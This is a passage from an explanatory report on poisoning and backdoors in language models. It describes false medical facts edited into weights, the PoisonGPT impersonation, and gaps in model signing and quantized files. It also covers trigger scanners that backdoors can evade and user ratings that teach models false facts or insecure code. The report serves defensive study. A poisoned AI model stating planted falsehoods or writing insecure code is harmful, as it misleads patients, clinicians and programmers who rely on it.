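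The errors also spread to related questions. After an edit inserted the false claim that nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, GPT-J repeated the claim in several other contexts. Across all the statements, free-text answers became more similar to the false claim, and the difference was statistically significant. However, the similarity measure is crude because it compares numerical summaries of two texts, so an answer that denied the claim could also score as similar to it.

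The team wrote 1,048 false statements, each related to a question from the US medical licensing exam, and inserted them into Llama-3 8B. The model then changed 36% of its answers. Some of those answers may have been wrong already, so the share of newly wrong answers could be lower.

Han and colleagues also found that their edit worked better than fine-tuning a layer on the same false statements, and disturbed unrelated answers less. They use the fine-tuning to represent data poisoning, but the comparison doesn't establish which attack is stronger. The fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a single statement, whereas Alber and colleagues' articles were mixed with 100 billion other tokens from the start of training.

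### Why standard tests missed the damage

Alber and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. One was MedQA, whose English test set has 1,273 questions from medical board exams. The team's defence used a medical knowledge graph with 416,302 relations. Even if every MedQA question tested a different relation, the test set would cover only 0.3% of those in the graph.

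Models this small may also have been guessing at many of the exam questions, in which case their scores couldn't reveal much damage. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, a far more capable model, on poisoned medical examples also left its scores on MedQA and two other medical benchmarks about the same.

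Han and colleagues' edits left perplexity unchanged. This is unsurprising because perplexity is calculated from the average loss over every token in a test. If an edit raised the loss by 5 on ten tokens out of a million, the average loss would rise by 0.00005 and perplexity by 0.005%.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on how hospitals should supervise these models, concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign of safety. It recommends checking the models' answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

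### Repairs that did not clearly work

Alber and colleagues first tried three simpler remedies. They told the 0.001% model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harm. They also added the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts to each prompt. For the third, they fine-tuned a model with 0.1% poison on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content.

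This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as the researchers acknowledge, these models had not been trained to follow instructions or to use documents supplied with a prompt. An improvement would also be hard to detect when few answers are harmful to begin with. With 200 answers in each group, a remedy that cut the rate of harmful answers from 7% to 3.5% would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

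### Checking an answer against a graph

The team's own defence leaves the poisoned weights as they are and checks what the model writes. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts joined by relations such as "may treat" or "may cause". The graph, called BIOS, has 21,706 concepts after the team removed synonyms. The check works as follows:

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
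2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches matches each part of a claim to the closest entry in the graph. "Lung cancer", for instance, matches "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program uses that.
3. The program looks for the matched relation between the two concepts. If the graph contains it, the claim passes.
4. If the claim was a negative one, the program reverses the result.
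5. The program flags the claims that fail.

Suppose a poisoned model writes that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). GPT-4 extracts "aspirin, treats, hemorrhagic stroke", and the matching step turns "treats" into the graph's "may treat". The graph has no such relation between the two, so the program flags the claim. If the model had written that aspirin does *not* treat hemorrhagic stroke, the search would still find no match, but the program would detect the "not", reverse the result and let the claim pass.

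### More than half the harmless passages flagged

The defence caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the precision as 81.3%, but F1 would then be 86.3% instead of the reported 85.7%. In the original tables, 81.3% is the recall for single claims.

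The supplement also gives the accuracy, 78.1%, which makes it possible to work out the rest. For every 1,000 passages in the test, the results were roughly:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 657 | 58 | 715 |
| Harmless | 161 | 124 | 285 |

The check therefore flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. Precision was still high because more than 70% of the test passages were harmful. A program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 of about 83%, so the check's 85.7% is a small improvement.

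In ordinary use, harmful answers would be much rarer. If 7% of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 64 of the 70 but also flag about 520 harmless ones. Only one flagged answer in nine would be harmful, so doctors would soon ignore the warnings. A hospital could use a check like this to choose which answers a second system examines, but not to block answers automatically.

When tested on claims taken straight from the graph and on false claims made by shuffling them, the lookup caught 98.8% of the false claims and raised no false alarms. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from extracting claims from ordinary prose and from gaps in the graph. UMLS, a larger medical vocabulary, did worse as a reference because it contained only about 11% of the true relations in the test.

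### What the graph leaves out

The check treats a relation that is missing from the graph as false. It will therefore flag every correct recommendation of a new treatment until somebody adds that treatment to the graph. Gaps also let through false negative claims, a common form of vaccine misinformation. If the graph doesn't record that a vaccine prevents a certain disease, the check will accept the false claim that it doesn't.

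The relations listed in the supplement also leave out doses. They cover treatments, causes, side effects, interactions, contraindications and diagnoses. A graph without doses can't flag one of Han and colleagues' examples, in which a model doubles the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), a dose that can damage the liver.

Specialised drug software could check some of these claims. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which established systems found 280 clinically relevant drug interactions and GPT-4, now an old model, found 80.

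The reference also has to be independent of the training data. BIOS is only partly independent, because a program compiled it from PubMed, which also supplies most of the medical text in The Pile. A fraudulent or outdated paper could put the same error into both the model and the graph, and the check would then miss it. A safer reference would draw on sources that the model's developer didn't use, such as a hospital's own reviewed guidelines.

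An attacker who can edit the graph can also make a false claim pass the check. But a graph is a classical knowledge base, so it is far easier to protect and repair than the weights it is used to check. The hospital would also have to protect the language model that extracts the claims, since any claim it leaves out is never checked against the graph.

### Which check catches which attack

The table is based on the assumptions that the false articles were on the web before the developer collected them and that somebody edited the weights after the developer released them.

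| Check | False articles in the training text | False statement edited into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the training data | Misses it, because the articles were there when the developer computed the hash | Misses it, because the data did not change |
| Hash of the weights | Misses it, because the file is the one the developer released | Catches it, if the original hash is available |
| General benchmarks or perplexity | Missed it in tests | Missed it in tests |
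| Direct question about the false fact | Can catch it, if the tester knows the right answer | Can catch it, if the tester knows the right answer |
| Knowledge graph | Caught 91.9% of harmful passages | Untested, but should work the same way |

Han and colleagues suggest hashing the original weights "or a subset". Hashing only a subset would be a mistake, because their edit changes only one layer. A hash of half the layers would miss an edit to any layer in the other half.

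Hospitals also fine-tune models for their own use, which legitimately changes the hash. The team therefore proposes a permanent record of every update, with automated medical tests and clinician approval before anyone accepts a new version, but hasn't tried this at scale. The automated tests would need to cover individual facts, because the edited models could pass a general test.

### Comparing several models

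Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, propose asking several models the same question and having clinicians review the cases where the answers differ. The models could come from different companies or be earlier versions of the same model. The paper draws on 41 studies and eight hypothetical attacks, and it estimates that poisoning in health care would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. The estimate isn't based on recorded incidents, and the paper describes the proposed comparisons as unvalidated.

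The method should work fairly well against edited weights, because an untouched copy of the model would answer differently from the edited one when asked about the false fact. It would work less well against false articles on the open web, because several developers may have collected the same articles, and their models could then give the same wrong answer.

False claims can also reach an untampered model through its input. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a large study in which models tended to accept false statements written in confident clinical language, such as a made-up recommendation in a discharge note. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that a hospital may attribute an error to an attack on the running system when the error was in the model before deployment.

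A hospital that finds a false answer can first repeat the question without any patient notes or retrieved documents. If the error remains, the hospital can ask the same question of a fresh copy of the developer's original model, after checking the copy's hash. A correct answer suggests that the hospital's own version changed after release, through tampering or the hospital's own fine-tuning. If the fresh copy is also wrong, that points to the developer's training, though the error could be an ordinary mistake.

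## Checking a finished model that someone else may have altered

In 2023 Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to trace where AI models come from, published an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they changed one fact with ROME, a method for editing a model's weights similar to the one used to plant the false medical statements. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI".

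On ToxiGen, a test for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is a weak test of the edit, because moon landings are irrelevant to toxic language. Still, the result shows that a site that screened uploads with a general benchmark would probably have accepted the model.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) calls the project a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Users had downloaded the model over 40 times, according to Motherboard, Vice's technology site. The model's page had a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, but no warning that the model would spread false information. Mithril's chief executive thought most of the users were researchers who knew about the edit.

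AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports a real attack that used the same disguise. A Hugging Face repository posing as an OpenAI release infected Windows computers with software that steals information. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers may have inflated the number. A malware scanner was the right tool for finding this attack because it used ordinary malware, but a scanner would find nothing wrong with PoisonGPT, where the weights themselves were altered.

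### Signing every file in the model

Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload to EleutherAI's account, so the PoisonGPT disguise depended on users misreading a name. With a digital signature, a program can check the publisher's identity instead. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

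1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It records the signature in a public log, if the publisher uses Sigstore, a free signing service.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch fails the check.

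Publishers traditionally keep one private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how its service avoids this risk. The publisher logs in and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. A log entry lets users verify the signature after the certificate expires.

If a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, the log only makes the release visible. Somebody at the company has to watch the log and notice the unauthorised signature. Sigstore also says the log prevents such releases, which seems too strong.

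*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It recommends a second signature at publication. Users should verify the model when they download it and, ideally, again just before they load it.

### Who signs models

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA tells users to check a model by downloading it, its signature and the company's public certificate, then running a single command.

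Other publishers are still trying out model signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check its Granite models but calls signing an experimental feature. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* is a preview version of the signing tool.

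Signing could have exposed PoisonGPT if EleutherAI had signed the original model and the user's software had required EleutherAI's signature, which the impostor could not have produced. But anyone can sign a model under their own name. The impostor could have signed PoisonGPT as the misspelled account, and a user who copied the expected name from the fake page would have accepted the signature as valid. The expected name has to come from somewhere else, such as a list of approved publishers that the user's organisation keeps.

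Signing a model protects against a malicious site altering it on its way to the user, but only if the user checks the signature. CoSAI therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that signing completely eliminates this risk. Few download scripts for the face datasets checked the published hashes, and there is little reason to expect users to check models more often unless the software does it by default.

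### Files that the signature leaves out

Some publishers sign only the weights. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its template, which arranges the user's message and the developer's instructions into the text the model receives. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters the template but not the signed weights. Signing the whole bundle, including the template, and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper finds that publishers on open model sites rarely do this because they expect users to edit the templates.

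Signatures leave a larger gap for quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to make the file small enough for an ordinary computer. A 4-bit version, for example, stores each weight as one of 16 codes. A third party usually makes the quantized file, and the developer's signature does not cover it because its hash differs from the original's. The third party can sign the new file, but that only proves who made it, and someone who planted a false fact while quantizing the model could sign it too.

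A user could check a quantized model for tampering by quantizing the original weights again and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often the published information makes this possible. They could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. The inputs needed to repeat the quantization were available for 148, but none recorded the computing environment, such as the compiler and arithmetic settings, so none provided enough information for the check.

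These details matter because the quantizing program rounds weights. It chooses a step size for each block of weights and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.25 lies exactly between two steps and three. A tiny difference in how two computers calculate the step can then make one store 2 and the other 3, so the hashes don't match.

The result of 0 out of 198 makes the problem look worse than it is. GGUF has no field for the computing environment, so publishers could hardly have recorded it there. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce the files in four repositories. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files, but when they added two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on a common type of processor. One compiler setting made the results identical on every platform tested and raised perplexity by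 only 0.06%. Publishers could fix most of the problem by agreeing on that setting and recording a few others.

Until they do, a user can only measure whether the differences between two copies are larger than rounding would explain. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion, could pass as rounding. A carefully targeted edit escaped the measurement completely, and an implanted fact is likely to come from such an edit. Even an exact match would not show whether someone had designed the original weights to become harmful when honestly quantized.

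### When the publisher signs a poisoned model

CoSAI lists three kinds of statement that a publisher might sign: that a file has a certain hash, that a certain process produced the model, and that the model has some property, such as a test score. As with signed data, the signature shows who vouches for the statement, not whether it is true. If the statement proves false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that publisher less in future.

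This works against publishers who lie but not those who are mistaken. A developer whose web crawl included 250 poisoned documents would sign the resulting model in good faith, and every user's check would succeed. Proofs about the training run would not help either, because the developer would have trained the model as claimed.

The user then has to examine the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne divide this work into black-box tests, which only query the model, and white-box tests, which also inspect its weights. They consider both underdeveloped.

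### Reconstructing a trigger

Testers can search for a backdoor's trigger without trying every possible one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential method for doing this in image classifiers. If a network has a backdoor, a small patch can be enough to make it classify a picture of any road sign as a "speed limit" sign, whereas a clean network should do so only if much of the picture is changed.

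The method needs the network and some clean pictures. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that sends nearly all pictures to that class. It does this with the same kind of gradient steps as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch changes. The quantity to minimise is:

average loss when the chosen class counts as the right answer + λ × size of the patch

The number λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. Suppose a network recognises seven road signs, and the smallest patches for six of them cover 95, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110 pixels. The patch for "speed limit" covers only 20. The median of the seven is 102, and the median distance from it is 6 pixels. The anomaly index of the "speed limit" patch is:

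(102 − 20) / (1.4826 × 6) = 9.2

The constant 1.4826 makes the median distance comparable with a standard deviation. *Neural Cleanse* treats a class as suspicious if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2. The other six classes in the example score 0.9 or less. In the paper's experiments, poisoned networks scored above 3 and clean ones below 2.

The owner can also use the reconstructed patch to repair the network, by adding it to clean pictures and training the network on them with their correct labels. The method assumes that one small patch works on almost any picture, but an attacker can use a trigger that covers the whole picture faintly or changes from one picture to the next. A clean network may also have such a patch, for example if two classes look alike.

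### Searching for triggers in text

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, so a tester can't search for a trigger for each, as they could for a classifier with seven classes. The tester also can't change one word gradually into another, as they could the colour of a pixel. Testers usually get round both problems by picking one unwanted behaviour and using gradients to choose which tokens to try swapping.

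In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested ways to find the planted trigger in about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that get a model to drop its safety rules whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

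Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after trying it, but finding the right trigger to try is harder. Unlike Hughes and colleagues, real defenders can't make sure the trigger is on the list, and they wouldn't know where in the prompt to insert it. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion answers. The method is therefore realistic only for very short triggers. Most of the models were also fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned, so their backdoors may be easier to find than one planted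 by a few hundred documents.

The failed searches still revealed that some backdoored models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, and that some scored very differently on a test of truthfulness. Poor safety training could have the same effects, so these signs justify a closer look at a model but don't prove tampering.

A trigger may also be a meaning rather than a phrase, such as any mention that a certain year has arrived. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activations to work back from a known bad action to this kind of trigger. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

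### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid guessing triggers by making use of memorisation. Language models can repeat parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples in particular. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how their scanner uses this:

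1. It prompts the model with special markers from its chat template, which often makes the model output fragments of training text.
2. It picks out suspicious strings from that text.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the strings by how strongly they behave like triggers.

Two reactions are especially informative. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. When a trigger is present, attention among the trigger's tokens becomes almost independent of the rest of the prompt. The second is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

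entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises the probability of one token to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger phrase, because part of it, sometimes a single token, often activates the backdoor. Further training on clean text may remove this advantage, since it made the backdoored Pythia model stop reacting to near-copies of its trigger.

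*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies.

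Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a customer can only reach over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It can also miss some kinds of backdoor.

An outside test shows how much this approach depends on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series. The model produced 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor, though it would not have activated it. The paper's own scoring method ranked this text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers. The test did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which handles fixed phrases best, and the trigger here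 was a manner of speaking.

Banerjee and Aarne mention that an attacker can also hide a backdoor by requiring several triggers at once. A scanner that tries one string at a time could then rank each trigger as harmless.

The scanner would not help with PoisonGPT at all, because an implanted fact has no trigger to reconstruct.

### A balanced test and a real collection of models

The largest organised effort to test such detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models that the teams had not seen. Some detectors reconstructed triggers, while others looked for statistical traces in the weights. The programme also encountered "natural" trojans, which make false alarms hard to avoid because a clean model responds to some small change in its input as if somebody had planted a backdoor.

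About half of the models in a typical TrojAI test set contained a backdoor. This even split is sensible for comparing detectors, but, as with the medical fact check, it makes their warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. On 100 poisoned and 100 clean models, a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would be right in 90 of its 95 warnings. On a site with 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned, the same detector would be right in 90 of about 5,085 warnings.

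A hospital choosing between three models has an easier task than the site's owner because it can reject any model that a scanner flags. A false alarm removes only one option.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners still can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved this separately for testers who can only query the model and for testers who can also read its weights.

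The result for testers who can only ask questions applies to any classifier. It assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which model signing assumes too. The attacker adds a component that checks whether fine details of the input, such as the last decimal places, form a valid signature under the attacker's key. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. A tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so they will never see the altered model and the original give different answers. But someone who can read the weights might notice the added component.

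Hiding a backdoor from people who have the weights is harder, and the proof covers only simple models. The main such model uses random Fourier features. Its first layer is many cosine waves with random frequencies, and training adjusts only how the waves are added up. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly but draws the frequencies from a distribution with a hidden pattern.

A one-input example shows the pattern's effect. The score is 0.5 cos(2πx) + 0.2 cos(6πx) + 0.1 cos(10πx), where a positive score means "normal" and a negative one means "fault". The frequencies 1, 3 and 5 are all odd, so adding 0.5 to x shifts each wave by an odd number of half-turns and changes the sign of every cosine. This reverses the answer for any input. For example, the score is 0.8 at x = 0 and −0.8 at x = 0.5. With ordinary frequencies, such as 1.3, 2.2 and 4.1, the shift would change each wave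 by a different amount.

Anyone could spot the odd numbers in this example. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the pattern exists only along one secret direction and includes some noise. Detecting whether such a direction exists is called the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers have good reason to think it is hard, because an efficient algorithm for it would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have failed to solve for decades. The security of ML-DSA, the signature standard that Dahme used for the vehicle recordings, depends on related problems.

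Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. This proof instead assumes that a hidden direction involving only a few of the inputs is hard to detect in data that otherwise look random.

Neither white-box proof covers a deep network in which training adjusts every layer, so neither covers a modern language model. The attacker also has to control the training, or at least its random numbers, and somebody who plants documents on the web doesn't. The theorem therefore allows for a scanner that finds most backdoors made by ordinary poisoning, but it rules out a general guarantee that a model is clean because it passed a test.

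In the cosine model, the attacker deviates from honest training only in the choice of random frequencies, so an auditor could check those. If the seed were drawn publicly, the same safeguard as for a training run, the auditor could recompute the frequencies and find the substitution without having to recognise the pattern.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an owner can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, provided the right answers follow a simple enough rule.

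Suppose the paper in a press stretches by exactly three units for each unit of tension, and a network has learned this. Somebody has tampered with the network so that it answers 99 for a tension of 5. The owner never asks about 5 directly. Instead, the owner picks a random number r, asks about 5 + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first:

- With r = 2, the result is 21 − 6 = 15.
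- With r = 4, the result is 27 − 12 = 15.
- With r = 7, the result is 36 − 21 = 15.

The right answer is 15. A random question might occasionally use another altered input, so the owner repeats the process and takes the median. The attacker can't prepare for the questions, because each one looks like a random input and reveals nothing about the 5.

This requires the network to be right on most inputs, which the owner can test, and the true relationship to be close to linear or to a polynomial. For a polynomial, a longer version of the same calculation works. An attacker can't break the second condition by building the network differently, because it concerns the real world.

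This method protects one answer at a time. Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors also give a method that removes every backdoor at once, but it takes more computation and requires a different kind of simple rule, in which the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s and the right answers depend largely on a few parities. A parity is whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Both methods need only the model's answers, so they also work when its weights are secret.

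No such rule connects a drug's name with its dose. A hospital can't work out one drug's dose by asking about two random drugs and subtracting, so the proofs don't help with factual knowledge. They could suit a network that estimates a physical quantity if engineers know the form of the relationship, but then the engineers could often fit the formula themselves from a few trusted measurements.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the language models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. However, Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic. An owner who doesn't know the trigger also can't test whether the removal worked.

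The owner could instead watch for the backdoor while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers could detect when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave from its internal activations. They scored misbehaviour higher than normal behaviour in more than 99% of comparisons, even when their training data did not include the trigger. The paper cautions that this result may not hold for other model families, or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known classifier.

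## When users' ratings rewrite what a model states as fact

A model that passed every check at release can change later if its developer keeps training it on users' feedback. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with each answer, and some developers use the clicks as training data.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay is the best-known warning about learning from users. During its about 16 hours online in March 2016, it posted tweets denying the Holocaust and insulting a prominent game developer (Ingram, 2016).

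The usual account is that Tay learned this from its users. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, describes pranksters from the message boards 4chan and 8chan starting offensive conversations, which Tay then imitated. Microsoft also suggested in its first statement that Tay's learning was responsible: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

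The security blog flyingpenguin disputes this in *Repeat After Me* (2016), arguing that Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user dictated, and that almost all the offensive tweets came from it. The blog also quotes The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words. That finding is weaker than the blog's claim, and Gizmodo notes that some of the replies were unprompted. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered with a remark about Hitler.

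Even the unprompted replies don't prove that Tay learned from its attackers. Microsoft had also built it from public data, so the remark about Hitler could have come from that data. Microsoft's head of research admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but Vanian notes that he didn't say what it was. Hershkovitz, who adds that Microsoft never disclosed the technical details, still classes Tay as data poisoning, as does the NIST taxonomy. Users clearly controlled much of what Tay published, but nobody outside Microsoft has established that their messages changed what it had learned.

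The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are better evidence that people target systems through feedback. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked.

### From a thumbs-up to new weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

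A simpler method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains directly on rated answers. Each record holds a prompt, the model's answer and a rating f, which is 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The loss for one record is:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. r is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its old version, and β sets how much the ratings matter relative to staying close to that version.

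At the start r and z are both 0, so every record has a loss of 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training makes an approved answer ten times as likely while z stays near 0, r rises to 2.3 and the loss falls to 1 − σ(0.23) = 0.44. If the user had disapproved, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.56. Training therefore makes approved answers more common and disapproved ones rarer, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true.

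Developers had reasons to consider training on users' ratings safe. Users can rate answers but can't write the ones that go into the training data, and each person's ratings are mixed with everyone else's. Earlier research had also found that training on preferences mostly changes a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, and leaves its knowledge unchanged. Users seemed able only to choose among answers the model was already likely to give.

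### What one user's ratings changed

Hilel, Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested these assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). They first measured an upper bound on the attack's effect by giving the attacker direct access to the training data. They made up two animals and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, including 200 approved answers that described one of the animals as real. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave false answers to 93% of open ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

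Approvals can therefore teach a model new "facts". But the researchers had written the approved answers themselves, which an ordinary user can't do.

In the main experiments, the attacker was a user who controlled only prompts and ratings. The attacker's prompt contained the false statement and led the model to repeat it in some answers, which the attacker then approved. Both the prompt and the answer went into the training data. Part of the effect carried over to questions that didn't include the prompt, so the model hadn't just learned to repeat the statement after similar prompts. The multiple-choice results below are for 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000.

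| What the ratings promoted | False or unsafe choice before | Afterwards | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up animals | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the message | No effect at ordinary doses |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect at ordinary doses |
| Insecure program code | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

The results for open questions matter most, because people rarely offer a chatbot two statements to choose from. When asked an open question, the model gave the same answers as before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. It gave false answers only in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and then only 16% of the time. An ordinary user could therefore make this model prefer a made-up fact fairly easily, but making it state that fact in answer to an open question took far more poisoned ratings.

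The model left out a security check in 60% of open programming tasks. Hilel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to induce because the model could already write it, and the ratings only had to make it the preferred choice. That partly supports the older view of what ratings can do, but a firm whose programmers use the model is still at risk.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total, as it did in the experiment with 250 documents. For the financial news, 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings produced the false choice 75% to 87% of the time. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, raising the number of ordinary ones from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered the rate only from 85% to 73%. Hilel and colleagues think the ordinary ratings have so little effect because they concern other subjects.

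Some of the numbers of poisoned ratings are uncertain because the first version of the paper, from July 2025, disagrees with the revised one. The revision seems to attribute the 73% to 100 poisoned ratings, while the first version gives 1,000. For the 53% for insecure code, the revision gives 200 and the first version gives 2,000. A developer deciding how many ratings to accept from one person would need to know which version is right.

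The researchers also tried a second training method, direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They call the effects comparable, but they report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. This shows at most that the attack isn't limited to KTO.

Hilel and colleagues simulated the updates, and their main results come from one fairly small model. The "ordinary" ratings came from a public dataset on which Zephyr had already trained, so they gave it little new to learn. In a real service, some users might see the false claim and disapprove of it. Commercial developers also combine ratings with other signals and may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. Hilel and colleagues didn't test any defences, so the evidence for each one has to come from elsewhere.

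### Limiting what one account can contribute

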